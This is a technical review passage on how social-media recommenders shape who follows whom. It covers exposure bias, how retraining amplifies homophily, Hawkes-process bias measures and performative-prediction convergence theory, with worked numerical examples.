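The comparison group's algorithm also changed during the experiment. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues point out in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* (2024) that Meta made 63 emergency changes to the feed around the election. In their data, untrustworthy news fell by about 24% as a share of all news views during a period that overlapped with the study. The experiment may therefore have compared the chronological feed with an algorithm that showed less untrustworthy news than usual. This mostly concerns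 the results on untrustworthy content, but it also means that $a$ was not constant.

Studies in which people leave a platform offer some indirect support for the follow mechanism, because deactivating an account removes posts from followed accounts as well as those the algorithm adds. Gauthier and colleagues cite two such experiments. In the first, from 2018, leaving Facebook reduced political polarisation. In the second, during the 2020 election, leaving Facebook reduced reported votes for Trump, although the effect missed the significance threshold set in advance. These results are consistent with the mechanism but could also have other causes, since people who leave a platform give up everything else on it, including contact with friends.

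### How much of the loop the experiment covers

Participants in the X experiment had either chosen their original feed or never changed the default. Those on the chronological feed were slightly older, more often had a college degree and used X more for serious news. Gauthier and colleagues reweighted each group to match the other on such characteristics and got similar results. They acknowledge that people who seek out a chronological feed may differ in other ways, such as wanting more control, and may react differently to the same posts. This weakens the explanation for the asymmetry, because the two experiments involved different kinds of people. It does not undermine the estimated effect of switching on the algorithmic feed, which comes from random assignment among people who had all started on the chronological feed.

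The finding that people keep following accounts after the algorithm is switched off comes from long-standing algorithmic users, whose follow lists hardly differed after seven weeks on the chronological feed. No group had the algorithm switched on and then off again during the experiment. The paper therefore says only that persistent follows help explain the asymmetry, whereas University of St.Gallen's *Algorithm on X effects political views in the USA* (2026) presents them as the explanation.

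The researchers collected follow data once, at the end, for 48% of the sample, so they cannot tell when or how a participant followed an account. The algorithmic feed also made people use X more, so some of the extra follows may have come from the platform's people recommender or from browsing profiles. The study reports ten measures of following, and the smallest P value for switching the algorithmic feed on is 0.010, whereas a strict correction for ten tests would require 0.005. That correction is too severe because the measures overlap heavily, and the comparison of chronological feeds gives a result in the same direction with a P value of 0.006. Still, the evidence for this path comes from a few hundred people on one platform during one summer.

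Nobody appears to have published a replication or formal reply yet. The outside researchers quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026) consider the work rigorous. One of them, Celia Díaz Catalán, notes that it does not cover how long the effect lasts or how the algorithm affects new users. New users may well be the most important case, since they don't follow anyone yet and the first accounts they see could strongly influence whom they follow.

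The experiment shows that recommended posts affect whom people follow, and that those follows affect which posts they later see in a chronological feed. A chronological feed is a simple case of fixed-rule feedback, because the same rule applies to a changed follow list. X may also have retrained its model during those seven weeks, which would have introduced learning feedback, but outsiders could not know. Even if it did, the 580 people whom researchers had moved to the algorithmic feed were far too few to change a model that learns from millions of users, so both groups faced practically the same model. Participants' new follows could change their own feeds, but the experiment could not show what happens when follows change across a whole platform and the recommender learns from them.

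## What retraining on its own effects does to a recommender

When a whole platform uses a recommender, users' responses to its recommendations change it at the next retraining. Platforms have good reasons to retrain. VK's friend recommender has learned nothing about people who joined after its last training run, which is partly why Utushkin and colleagues retrain it. In Koley and Digrajkar's simulator, the recommender's AUC fell from 0.85 to 0.71 within 50 steps if they never retrained it. But the new data reflect both what users want and what the recommender showed them.

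### Pairs the platform never showed

A model trained on a network usually treats missing ties as negative examples, so it learns that two people are a bad match even when they are unconnected only because they never came across each other. *Correcting Exposure Bias for Link Recommendation* (Gupta, Wang and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this exposure bias with citations, which are one-way ties like follows. A machine-learning researcher comes across 90% of the papers in her own field and 60% of those in physics. She would cite 80% of the papers she sees in either field, so she cites 72% of all the machine-learning papers and 48% of all the physics papers. A model trained on her citations then rates physics as less relevant to her.

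A researcher leaves 52 out of 100 physics papers uncited, and she would have cited 32 of those had she seen them. In her own field, she would have cited only 8 of the 28 uncited papers. Uncited papers are therefore least reliable as negative examples for the group with the least exposure.

VK's training log avoids part of this problem by leaving out pairs that the platform never suggested. But the model then has to extrapolate to those pairs from the ones that earlier rankers chose. Shopping sites have the same difficulty. *MELODI*, a ranking system for online purchases, learns only from products that the previous system displayed, and *MELODI* (2026) acknowledges that this limits what its industrial results can show.

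Accepted suggestions cause the opposite error. Ana may have accepted Ben mainly because he was at the top of her list, but the log records only that she accepted him. At VK, such a friendship affects the next model both as a positive example and as a tie in the graph. For each suggestion the model learns from, Utushkin and colleagues exclude ties formed after it or less than 30 minutes before it, but ties from suggestions made a year earlier remain.

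The standard correction gives more weight to examples that had little chance of appearing. Let $\pi$ be the probability that a user comes across a candidate, and $y$ the probability of a tie once that has happened. One of the estimators that Gupta and colleagues propose weights each pair by

$$\frac{1}{\pi}\ \text{ if there is a tie}, \qquad \frac{1-y}{1-\pi y}\ \text{ if there is none}.$$

For physics, the 48 citations count as $48/0.6 = 80$, and the 52 missing ones count as $52 \times 0.2/0.52 = 20$, which recovers the true rate of 80%.

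This requires knowing $\pi$. A social network records which suggestions it displayed, but not who met at a party or in somebody else's comments. Gupta and colleagues estimate $\pi$ from the data by assuming that it depends only on the two papers' fields. Small values of $\pi$ also produce huge weights, so a few unusual ties can dominate training. *Counterfactual Risk Minimization with IPS-Weighted BPR and Self-Normalized Evaluation in Recommender Systems* (2025) penalizes large weights for this reason. Weighting cannot correct for pairs that had no chance of meeting. A platform can reduce that problem by showing some candidates at random, one of the remedies that *MELODI* suggests, but some suggestions will then be worse.

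### From one round to the next

*Theoretical Modeling of the Iterative Properties of User Discovery* (2020) describes exposure bias as one round of a repeating bias. Gupta and colleagues use a simple model to work out the effects of this repetition. Each user gets one recommendation per round, and the resulting links are the only training data for the next round. The recommender estimates the linking rate for each field and recommends fields in proportion to these estimates.

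Suppose 60 of 100 users get a recommendation from their own field and 40 get one from another field. Users link to 80% of the own-field recommendations and 40% of the others, which makes 48 links and 16 links. The recommender divides both numbers by all 100 users and gets rates of 0.48 and 0.16. It recommends each kind in proportion to its rate, so next time it recommends the user's own field 75% of the time. If it had divided by the number of users who saw each kind, it would have found the true rates of 0.8 and 0.4 and recommended the user's own field 67% of the time in every later round.

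For two fields with observed linking rates $q_1$ and $q_2$, where $q = \pi y$, Gupta and colleagues prove that with many users the first field's share of recommendations after $t$ rounds approaches

$$\frac{c^t}{1+c^t}, \qquad c = \frac{q_1}{q_2}.$$

In the example of machine learning and physics, $c = 0.72/0.48 = 1.5$. Machine learning gets 60% of recommendations after one round, 88% after five and 98% after ten, although the two fields are equally relevant.

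Correcting for exposure replaces $c$ with the ratio of the true probabilities $y$. That ratio is 1 here, so the two fields keep equal shares. But if the fields differ even slightly in relevance, the compounding continues despite the correction. If the researcher would cite 80% of papers in one field and 70% in the other, $c$ is about 1.14, and the first field gets 94% of recommendations after 20 rounds.

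The model leaves out organic ties, which on a real platform would keep some evidence of people's own choices in the training data.

### A frozen and a retrained recommender

A small example shows how much difference retraining makes when organic ties continue to form. A network starts with 1,000 ties, 60% of them within-group. Each round adds 100 organic ties, also 60% within-group, and 100 recommended ties. The recommender learns a single number, the within-group share $w$ of the ties in its training data. The within-group share of the ties it produces is

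$$s(w) = \frac{w^2}{w^2+(1-w)^2}.$$

This formula squares the odds of a within-group tie. At $w = 0.6$, the odds are 3 to 2 in the training data and 9 to 4 among recommended ties, a probability of 69%.

If engineers train the recommender once and then freeze it, each round adds about 129 within-group ties out of 200, and the network tends to 64.6% within-group. If they retrain it on the whole network after every round, the share rises until new ties have the same within-group share as existing ones, which requires

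$$w = \tfrac12\big(0.6 + s(w)\big).$$

The only solution is $w = 0.75$. By then, 90% of recommended ties are within-group, while the share among organic ties is still 60%.

| Rounds | Total ties | Within-group share, frozen | Within-group share, retrained | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,400 | 61.3% | 61.4% | 0.1 |
| 5 | 2,000 | 62.3% | 62.9% | 0.6 |
| 10 | 3,000 | 63.1% | 64.5% | 1.4 |
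| 20 | 5,000 | 63.7% | 66.3% | 2.6 |
| 50 | 11,000 | 64.2% | 68.7% | 4.5 |
| Long run | – | 64.6% | 75.0% | 10.4 |

A two-round test would miss the feedback loop's effect. The runs differ by between one and two ties at that point, while chance alone typically changes the number of within-group ties by about ten. A large platform has less noise, but a difference of 0.1 points would still look negligible. Measuring only new ties helps a little. In the tenth round, 68.1% of new ties are within-group in the retrained run and 64.6% in the frozen run, a difference of 3.5 points, compared with 1.4 among all ties.

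Amplification depends on the shape of $s(w)$. If $s(w) = w$, the recommender reproduces the share of within-group ties in its data, and the network stays at 60% within-group ties however often engineers retrain. The loop amplifies that share only if within-group ties are more common among the recommendations than in the data the recommender learned from.

Ranking can cause this when the list is short, and so can users' choices. Suppose the platform suggests within-group candidates exactly in proportion to $w$, but users accept them 1.5 times as readily as other candidates. The frozen recommender again leads to 64.6%, and the retrained one leads to 68%.

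The choice of training data affects how quickly the share of within-group ties rises. If engineers retrain only on the ties from the latest round, both organic and recommended, 74% of new ties are within-group by the fifth round, compared with 67% if they use the whole network. The long-run share is 75% either way. The shopping simulation in *The Diversity Paradox revisited* falls between these two cases because, after the first year, it retrains on the latest twelve months plus a fixed set of initial data. Leaving out organic ties has a larger effect. If a recommender learned only from the previous round's accepted suggestions, the within-group share of the ties it produced would rise from 69% in the first round to 84% in the second and 96% in the third.

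A bias can also build up across users without narrowing what each user gets. Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2025), in *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, periodically retrained shopping recommenders on simulated purchases based on Amazon data. Individual customers bought a wider range of products, but purchases across all customers became concentrated on fewer, more popular ones.

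### Measuring reinforcement as it happens

*How Predicted Links Influence Network Evolution* (Perez, Romero and colleagues, 2026) directly compares fixed and retrained recommenders. It also tries to separate choice homophily from induced homophily using a Hawkes process, a model in which each event temporarily makes further events more likely. Seismologists use such models for earthquakes and aftershocks.

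Here an event is a new tie or another interaction between two users. For events between groups $i$ and $j$, the expected number per unit of time is

$$\lambda_{ij}(t) = \mu_{ij} + \sum_{(k,l)}\ \sum_{\text{past events } s}\alpha_{(i,j),(k,l)}\, e^{-\beta(t-s)},$$

where the inner sum covers past events between groups $k$ and $l$. The baseline rate $\mu_{ij}$ stands for choice. Each past event adds $\alpha$ to the rate, and this addition fades at speed $\beta$. Perez and colleagues interpret the added part as feedback, which includes both the network's own dynamics and the algorithm.

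If events excite only later events of the same kind, the average rate settles at $\mu/(1-\alpha/\beta)$, provided $\alpha$ is smaller than $\beta$. With $\mu = 0.8$, $\alpha = 0.6$ and $\beta = 1$, the long-run rate is 2, of which 0.8 comes from the baseline and 1.2 from excitation.

Their instantaneous bias measure is the within-group share of the current rate:

$$B_{\text{inst}}(t) = \frac{\lambda_{\text{within}}(t)}{\lambda_{\text{within}}(t)+\lambda_{\text{cross}}(t)}.$$

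The usual alternative to $B_{\text{inst}}$ is the within-group share of all events so far, which changes slowly because old events count as much as new ones. Perez and colleagues show the difference in a simulation where within-group excitation rises and then falls. With their parameters, the long-run value of $B_{\text{inst}}$ is 0.82 in the middle phase and 0.57 in the last, while the cumulative share would still be about 0.70 at the end of the last phase.

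### What one retraining changed

The main experiment uses a simulated network of 300 users in three groups. At first there is no recommender, and each active user considers three candidates, chosen mostly for similarity on traits unrelated to the groups. The probability of a tie depends on the two users' groups and the candidate's rank and popularity. Next, Perez and colleagues train a link predictor on this network and use it to choose the candidates. In one version they keep the predictor's user vectors fixed for the rest of the run, and in the other they recompute the vectors once, halfway through.

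The predictor also favours similar users more strongly than the first phase did. If one candidate's similarity score is 0.2 higher than another's, the predictor is about seven times as likely to draw that candidate first, compared with 1.2 times in the first phase. The loop can amplify a pattern only if the predictor sharpens it in this way.

They tested two ordinary methods and four fairness-aware ones, each over ten runs:

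| Method | How it tries to limit group bias | $B_{\text{inst}}$, fixed | $B_{\text{inst}}$, retrained | "AUC" | "AUC 1" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graph convolutional network | It does not | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.97 |
| node2vec | It does not | 0.63 | 0.65 | 0.85 | 0.94 |
| CrossWalk | Steers random walks across group boundaries | 0.73 | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.96 |
| UGE | Discourages vectors that reveal a user's group | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
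| DeBayes | Accounts for groups separately from the vectors | 0.64 | 0.63 | 0.85 | 0.88 |
| FairDrop | Removes more within-group ties during training | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.84 | 0.84 |

Retraining raised the measure from 0.75 to 0.80 for the graph convolutional network. The measure fell slightly for DeBayes and FairDrop, although the fall for DeBayes is within the variation between runs. Perez and colleagues conclude that retraining amplifies homophily without fairness constraints. In their table, however, the measure also rose for two methods with such constraints, UGE and CrossWalk, and the increase for CrossWalk, from 0.73 to 0.81, was the largest of all.

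The results for UGE and CrossWalk may have been swapped. The appendix describes UGE as strongly reinforcing within-group ties and CrossWalk as treating group pairs almost uniformly, which is hard to reconcile with the table. Whether the table or the appendix is right, at least one fairness-aware method amplified homophily about as much as the ordinary network did.

FairDrop may have done better because it changes the training data, weakening the within-group ties that the loop keeps adding. But this kind of correction can also compound with each retraining. If engineers in the worked example removed a third of within-group ties before each retraining, the first round of recommended ties would be split evenly between within-group and cross-group. Eventually, though, the within-group share of the network's ties would fall to about 36%, below the 60% that people choose for themselves.

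The earlier people-recommender simulations lacked a comparison with and without retraining. This comparison includes only one retraining, so it cannot show how the frequency of retraining matters. It also changes two things at once, because recomputing the vectors lets the recommender both learn new parameters and use the current network. With fixed vectors, the recommender ignores new ties, which makes the model open-loop. Separating learning feedback from fixed-rule feedback would require a third run that applies the old parameters to the new network.

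### Why accuracy can rise

In the first of the table's two AUC columns, all six methods score between 0.84 and 0.86. In the second, the graph convolutional network reaches 0.97 while FairDrop stays at 0.84. The paper does not define "AUC 1". It may be the AUC after retraining or the AUC on a different set of ties, so we cannot conclude from the table that retraining made the predictors more accurate.

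Such a rise could occur, however, even if the model had learned nothing more about what people want. A crude model might use only whether two users belong to the same group, and score within-group pairs higher. With two groups of equal size and few ties per person, half of all unconnected pairs are within-group, and the model's AUC is $0.25 + w/2$. In the worked example, it rises from 0.55 at the start to 0.625 in the long run. The model predicts better because the recommender has increased the share of ties that are within-group, although people's preferences have not changed and the model has no new information about any individual.

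In an extreme case, two models that make opposite predictions can be equally accurate. Suppose Ana would connect with whichever of two strangers the platform suggested, and would never meet the other. If a model predicts that she will connect with the first and not the second, the platform suggests the first, and both predictions come true. The opposite predictions would also have come true, because the platform would have suggested the second.

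Perdomo (2025) gives a general version of this problem in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*. He proves that one can always find predictions that match the outcomes they influence, leaving no systematic error in the resulting data. But he constructs cases in which such predictions explain none of the variation in outcomes, while a different model would have led to outcomes it could predict far better. In his setting, predictions change outcomes but not the information the model starts from. Recommended ties change both, so his theorems do not apply directly to a retrained people recommender, though it too could show no systematic error and still predict poorly.

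The same problem affects the case for retraining in Koley and Digrajkar's simulator. Their retrained recommender keeps its AUC of about 0.85, but they measure it on interactions that its own recommendations influenced, with random pairs that never interacted as negative examples. The AUC therefore can't show whether the retrained model followed real changes in what users want or fitted the effects of its own earlier recommendations.

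A better test would use outcomes that the recommender did not affect. Gupta and colleagues could do this in a partly simulated citation network, because they knew which papers each author would have cited with full exposure. Correcting for exposure raised the AUC on those citations from 0.84 to 0.96. On a real network of 2.4 million papers, they could test only against the recorded citations, and the same correction barely changed the AUC (0.844 to 0.847). They expected this, because the recorded citations have the same gaps as the training data. A platform that judged the correction by its usual accuracy measure would see almost no benefit.

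### Does the Hawkes model separate choice from feedback?

The instantaneous bias is a useful description of which ties are currently forming, but interpreting its two parts as choice and feedback requires stronger assumptions.

To estimate the model, Perez and colleagues assume that events between one pair of groups never affect events between another pair. They explain that the observation periods are too short to estimate every effect. But the assumption excludes much of how networks form. For example, a tie between a man and a woman can lead to within-group ties through triadic closure.

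An example in their own appendix shows how much this can matter. It has two groups, men and women, and includes excitation between different kinds of ties:

| Model | Long-run within-group share |
|---|---|
| Baseline rates only | 0.867 |
| All excitation included | 0.873 |
| Excitation only between events of the same kind | 0.919 |

Feedback adds less than one percentage point to homophily in the full model, but appears to add five when the effects between different kinds of ties are removed. Refitting this simpler model to data would also change its other coefficients, so the error in practice could be smaller or larger.

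The baseline estimate is also questionable. Perez and colleagues divide the number of events by the length of the period, which gives the average rate of all events, including those caused by excitation. With $\alpha = 0.6$ and $\beta = 1$, that average is two and a half times the true baseline. The method is reasonable in their simulation because they estimate the baseline from the first phase, when earlier ties do not encourage later ones, but a real platform seldom has such a period.

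Even in the simulation, estimated excitation can be positive without feedback. When the vectors are fixed, nothing in the published procedure makes one new tie encourage another. Yet the estimated within-group excitation for the graph convolutional network was already between 0.58 and 0.69 before the retraining, probably because the baseline stays at its level from before the recommender. If the recommender produces more ties at a steady rate, the increase can only appear in the fitted model as excitation. Changes in preferences, or a news event that makes everyone more active, would also raise the estimate.

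Perez and colleagues also applied the model to German political retweets from 2021, with about 70,000 accounts and 581,000 interactions. $B_{\text{inst}}$ was high throughout and peaked in July, two months before the federal election. They explicitly disclaim a causal link. The data do not record what Twitter recommended and include no comparison with a network without recommendations, so they cannot show that an algorithm caused the peak.

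The measure is high partly because of how they defined the groups. They ran an algorithm that finds clusters of accounts that retweet each other heavily, then labelled each cluster left-wing or right-wing according to a few politically active accounts in it. Retweets within such groups are bound to be common. In the appendix, they report baseline rates about 30 times higher across the two camps than within them, and present this as evidence of polarisation. It would be evidence of the opposite, so the two terms are probably reversed.

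## Whether the loop settles down

In the worked example of retraining, the within-group share of ties rose towards a limit of 75%. Other loops grow without limit or alternate between two states. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2021) set out a general theory of when retraining settles down in *Performative Prediction*. They call a prediction performative if acting on it changes the outcome it describes. Predictions about friendships are performative because they determine whom the platform suggests, which affects who becomes friends.

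### Stable and optimal models

The theory starts from the distribution map $\mathcal{D}(\theta)$, which gives the distribution of the data that a platform would collect after deploying a model with parameters $\theta$. A loss function $\ell(z;\theta)$ measures how badly the model predicts an example $z$. Repeated risk minimisation, an idealised form of retraining, fits each new model to the data that the previous one produced:

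$$\theta_{t+1} = \arg\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{z\sim\mathcal{D}(\theta_t)}\,\ell(z;\theta).$$

A model is stable if retraining returns it unchanged, which means that no other model has a lower loss on the data it produced. A model is optimal if it has the lowest loss when each model faces the data that it would itself produce:

$$\theta_S = \arg\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{z\sim\mathcal{D}(\theta_S)}\,\ell(z;\theta), \qquad \theta_O = \arg\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{z\sim\mathcal{D}(\theta)}\,\ell(z;\theta).$$

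Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference with a biased coin, and their formulas also apply to friend suggestions. Let $X$ be 1 if a candidate belongs to the user's own group and −1 otherwise. The model predicts that the user will accept with probability $\tfrac12 + \theta X$. The true probability is $\tfrac12 + \mu X + \varepsilon\theta X$, where $\mu$ is the user's own preference and $\varepsilon$ is the effect of the prediction, perhaps because the platform displays likely matches more prominently. Under squared loss, the stable model has $\theta = \mu/(1-\varepsilon)$ and the optimal one has $\theta = \mu/(1-2\varepsilon)$. The table uses $\mu = 0.1$ and $\varepsilon = 0.2$.

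| Model | Predicted acceptance, own group | Actual acceptance, own group | Actual acceptance, other group | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted before any deployment | 60.0% | 62.0% | 38.0% | 0.2360 |
| Stable | 62.5% | 62.5% | 37.5% | 0.2344 |
| Optimal | 66.7% | 63.3% | 36.7% | 0.2333 |

The stable model's predictions are right on average. The optimal model exaggerates the difference between the groups, but its error is lower because the exaggeration moves acceptance rates further from 50%, which makes individual outcomes easier to predict. "Optimal" refers only to prediction error. In this example, the optimal model also leaves the largest gap between the groups and is the worst for integration.

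*Dissecting Performative Prediction*, a survey of the field by Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026), points out that stability and optimality do not generally imply each other. A platform can check stability by refitting a model to the data that model produced, but to check optimality it would need to know what data every other model would have produced, and it almost never knows this.

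### When retraining converges

Convergence depends on three quantities. The sensitivity $\varepsilon$ is the furthest that the data distribution can move when the parameters move by one unit. The smoothness $\beta$ is the fastest rate at which the slope of the loss can change as the parameters or the data change. The strong convexity $\gamma$ is the least curvature that the loss has as a function of the parameters. Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated risk minimisation converges to a single stable model if

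$$\varepsilon < \frac{\gamma}{\beta}.$$

Changing the model by one unit moves the data by at most $\varepsilon$, and changing the data by one unit moves the refitted model by at most $\beta/\gamma$. Each retraining therefore multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most $\varepsilon\beta/\gamma$, which is below one when the condition holds. Perdomo and colleagues also prove that stable and optimal models are at most $2L\varepsilon/\gamma$ apart, where $L$ is the maximum rate at which the loss changes with the data.

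Suppose a model predicts how many followers an account will gain in a week, and the platform promotes the account more when the prediction is higher. If the prediction is $\theta$, the account gains $10 + \varepsilon\theta$ followers. With squared error, each new model predicts last week's number, and $\beta = \gamma = 2$, so the condition is $\varepsilon < 1$. With $\varepsilon = 0.6$ and a first prediction of 10, the account gains 16 followers in the first week, 19.6 in the second and eventually 25 a week. With $\varepsilon = 1.2$, it gains 22, then 36.4, then 53.7, and more than 300 in the tenth week. A real account would eventually run out of potential followers, so the formula would stop applying.

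A loop can also oscillate. Suppose accounts grow only when promoted, and the platform promotes only accounts with low predicted growth. A low prediction then leads to growth, so the next model predicts growth, the platform withdraws the promotion and the growth stops. Perdomo and colleagues use an example of this form to show that a stable model need not exist. The sensitivity is unlimited here because a tiny change in the prediction can reverse the outcome. Lists of suggestions have similar thresholds, since a small change in score can move somebody onto or off a list of three. The average response of millions of users is probably smoother.

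### Data that depend on earlier models

The basic theory assumes that the data depend only on the current model. As Kehrenberg and colleagues put it, the environment reacts to each model as if it were the first. This assumption fits social networks poorly, because a friendship that one version of a recommender suggested may last through many later versions. Deploying the same model in different years produces different networks, so $\mathcal{D}(\theta)$ has no single value.

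Brown, Hod and Kalemaj (2022), in *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World*, replace the distribution map with a transition map, which also takes the previous data as an input:

$$d_t = \mathrm{Tr}(d_{t-1};\theta_t).$$

A stable outcome is now a pair. The model must have the lowest loss on the data, and deploying it again must leave the data unchanged. If $\varepsilon$ limits the effect of both the previous data and the model, retraining converges when

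$$\varepsilon\left(1+\frac{\beta}{\gamma}\right) < 1.$$

In the follower example, suppose each of last week's new followers also brings in $\varepsilon$ more this week through mediated ties. The weekly number of new followers then settles only if $\varepsilon$ is below 0.5, instead of below 1. At 0.4 it settles at 50. At 0.6, where it would settle in the basic model, it grows without limit, exactly as it did in the basic model at 1.2.

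This condition is too strict for most social networks. The smoothness $\beta$ is never smaller than $\gamma$, so $\varepsilon$ must be below 0.5. If 90% of the ties in the training data carry over from one round to the next, the effect of the previous data alone is 0.9, which is already above that limit. Such a loop may still converge, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

Persistent ties can also make a loop look settled when it is not. After 50 rounds in the worked example, new ties were a small part of the total, and the within-group share was rising by only 0.05 percentage points per round. An engineer who compared successive models would see almost no change, but the share was still more than six points below its long-run value.

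Brown and colleagues also analyse a slower procedure, in which the institution keeps each model in place until the data stop changing, then retrains. In their simulation of loan applicants who respond at different speeds, this needed fewer retrainings when feedback was weak or moderate, but more time overall. They define an optimal model as one with the lowest loss after being kept in place indefinitely, which on a network could mean many years.

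An institution has no clear way to verify that a fixed transition map exists, let alone measure its sensitivity. Testing a model on a few users first does not solve this. *Performative Learning Theory* (Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues, 2026) studies models trained on a sample and then deployed to a whole population. In the worst case, the sample fulfils the predictions while the population contradicts them, and the accuracy guarantee weakens as more people respond.

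### Which signals survive retraining

The conditions above require the model's influence to be small. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, shows that retraining can also converge when the influence is large, provided that part of the outcome does not depend on the model. Let the average outcome for a candidate $x$ be

$$a\,q(x) + b\,f(x),$$

where $q$ is the stable signal, such as how well two people would get on, $f$ is the deployed model's prediction and $b$ is the strength of feedback. If training adds a penalty $\delta f(x)^2$ on large predictions, the next model is

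$$f_{t+1}(x) = \frac{a\,q(x)+b\,f_t(x)}{1+\delta}.$$

For positive $b$, this converges whenever $\delta > b-1$, and the final predictions are proportional to $q$. So if the penalty is strong enough, the platform ends up ranking candidates by the stable signal, however strong the feedback is.

Suppose a platform predicts how many messages Ana would exchange with Ben and with Carla. The stable signal is 2 for Ben and 1 for Carla, but the first model wrongly predicts 1 for Ben and 5 for Carla. With $a = 1$, $b = 3$ and a penalty of $\delta = 6$, the predictions for Carla fall to 2.29, 1.12, 0.62 and 0.41 over four retrainings, while those for Ben fall to 0.71, 0.59, 0.54 and 0.52, so Ben moves ahead at the fourth. Without the penalty, both predictions grow without bound and Carla always stays ahead. The penalised predictions are in the right order but too low. The model predicts 0.5 messages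 with Ben, when Ana would actually exchange about 3.5. Hardt proves that rescaling all predictions to a fixed overall size after each retraining also recovers the order.

In the model of Gupta and colleagues, one of two equally relevant fields came to dominate. The model leaves out organic ties, so it has no stable signal to recover.

Several features of networks weaken Hardt's result. The final prediction for each candidate is its signal divided by $1+\delta-b(x)$, so differences in feedback between candidates can change the ranking. With $\delta = 3$, Ben scores 0.67 from a signal of 2 and feedback of 1, while Carla scores 1 from a signal of 1 and feedback of 3. Feedback probably differs on real platforms, since Twitter users were far more likely to accept suggestions of the most popular accounts. Organic ties are also an imperfect stable signal, because some are mediated. A stable signal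 can also be undesirable. If people prefer their own group regardless of the recommender, retraining will preserve that preference.

Recovery may also be slow. Hardt analyses language models that retrain on everything collected so far, including their own output, and the same arithmetic applies to a recommender that reproduces the within-group share in its data. Suppose 60% of organic ties are within-group, half of new ties are organic, and an earlier algorithm left 80% of all ties in the network within-group. The 20-point excess shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the network's size, so the network must grow a hundredfold before the excess falls to two points.

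### Predicting ties without assumptions about the network

In *From Fairness to Infinity*, Dwork, Hays and colleagues (2024) make no assumptions about how a network responds to predictions. At each step, the platform predicts the probability $p_t$ that a pair of users will be connected at the next step. It then observes the outcome $y_t$, which is 1 or 0 and may depend on the prediction. Their algorithm gives most weight to past errors on similar pairs and looks for a prediction at which the weighted errors roughly cancel out.

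The guarantee covers a chosen family of tests $f$, such as whether the pair comes from two particular groups or has three contacts in common. For each test, after $T$ predictions,

$$\left|\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbb{E}\big[(y_t-p_t)\,f(x_t,p_t)\big]\right| \le C\sqrt{T},$$

where $x_t$ describes the pair and the current network, and $C$ does not grow with $T$. If $C = 1$, the errors on cross-group pairs add up to at most 100 after 10,000 predictions. That is an average of two percentage points if half of the predictions concern such pairs, but 20 points if only 500 do. Small groups therefore need far more data before the guarantee means much.

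Dwork and colleagues describe their result for the case where predictions affect ties as a form of online performative stability. This means that no rule in a chosen comparison set would have had a noticeably lower average loss on the same sequence of pairs and outcomes. Another rule might still have led to a better network, because it would have produced a different sequence. Predictions can also become more accurate while segregation grows, as in the earlier retraining example.

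The loss can reflect aims other than accuracy, such as encouraging ties between groups. But the algorithm pursues these aims one decision at a time, and Dwork and colleagues leave planning for the whole network to future work.

### What stability tests leave out

Models of network growth often have simpler tests. In a Hawkes model like the one Perez and colleagues used, a matrix gives the average number of further events of each kind that one event directly triggers. If the matrix's spectral radius (its largest eigenvalue in absolute value) is below one, chains of events die out and activity does not explode. The usual test for a simulator uses the Jacobian, a matrix of how strongly each variable at the next step responds to a small change in each variable now. If all its eigenvalues are below one in absolute value at a fixed point, small disturbances there die out, although a large disturbance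 may still move the system elsewhere. Hardt gives a stronger test for retraining with linear feedback. The retraining converges from every starting point exactly when the spectral radius of the feedback matrix is below one.

A loop that passes such a test can still produce an unequal or segregated network. In the basic follower example, two accounts that would each gain 10 followers a week without promotion settle at 25 and 50 a week if their sensitivities are 0.6 and 0.8.

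A test can even favour segregation. Suppose people have no preference between two groups of equal size, 80% of new ties come from the recommender, and engineers refit it to the latest round of ties. As in the earlier retraining example, the recommender squares the odds of a within-group tie, so the within-group share of new ties follows

$$w_{t+1} = 0.2\times 0.5 + 0.8\,\frac{w_t^2}{w_t^2+(1-w_t)^2}.$$

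A share of 50% stays at 50% if nothing disturbs it, but the formula's slope there is 1.6, so any small deviation grows by about 60% with each retraining. If the share rises to 51% by chance, it is above 80% after eight retrainings and eventually reaches 89%. The slope at 89% is about 0.25, so small deviations shrink. The segregated network is therefore stable and the integrated one is not, although nobody in the model prefers segregation.

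### When rewarding engagement breaks the loop

A loop can also fail without any retraining if the platform gives engagement too much weight. *Pathological Regimes of Closed-Loop Recommendation Systems over Social Networks* (Mariano and Frasca, 2026) studies a recommender that knows every user's opinions and continuously chooses what position to show each user on each topic. As in the earlier opinion models, the ties between users stay fixed.

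The recommender minimises a total cost over time. Agreement between a recommendation and the user's opinion, which stands for engagement, lowers the cost with weight $w_E$. Four penalties raise it: $w_P$ for extreme opinions, $w_D$ for distance from the opinions people would hold without recommendations, $w_X$ for strong recommendations, and $w_C$ for a mismatch between recommendation and opinion. An optional fifth penalises differences between what neighbours see. If the weights are the same for all users and topics, the problem is well behaved when

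$$w_D + w_P + w_C > \frac{(w_E+2w_C)^2}{4(w_X+w_C)}.$$

With all four penalties set to 1, engagement can have a weight of up to about 2.9.

Mariano and Frasca construct five examples of what can go wrong at or beyond this limit. In some, a best policy exists but opinions diverge under it. In one example, ten users all influence each other. Their disagreements shrink, but their average opinion on one topic grows without bound, so a platform that monitored only the differences between users would miss the growth.

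In another example, no best policy exists. After a change of variables, a user's opinion $x$ follows $\dot{x} = -x+v$, where $v$ is the adjustable part of the recommendation, and the cost is the integral of $v^2-x^2$ over time. If the opinion starts at 1 and the platform sets $v = (1-\epsilon)x$, the cost is $-1+\epsilon/2$. As long as $\epsilon$ is positive, making it smaller slows the fading of the opinion and lowers the cost, but at $\epsilon = 0$ the opinion never fades and the cost jumps to zero. In the last example, the pull of people's inner beliefs rules out a steady policy of the standard form.

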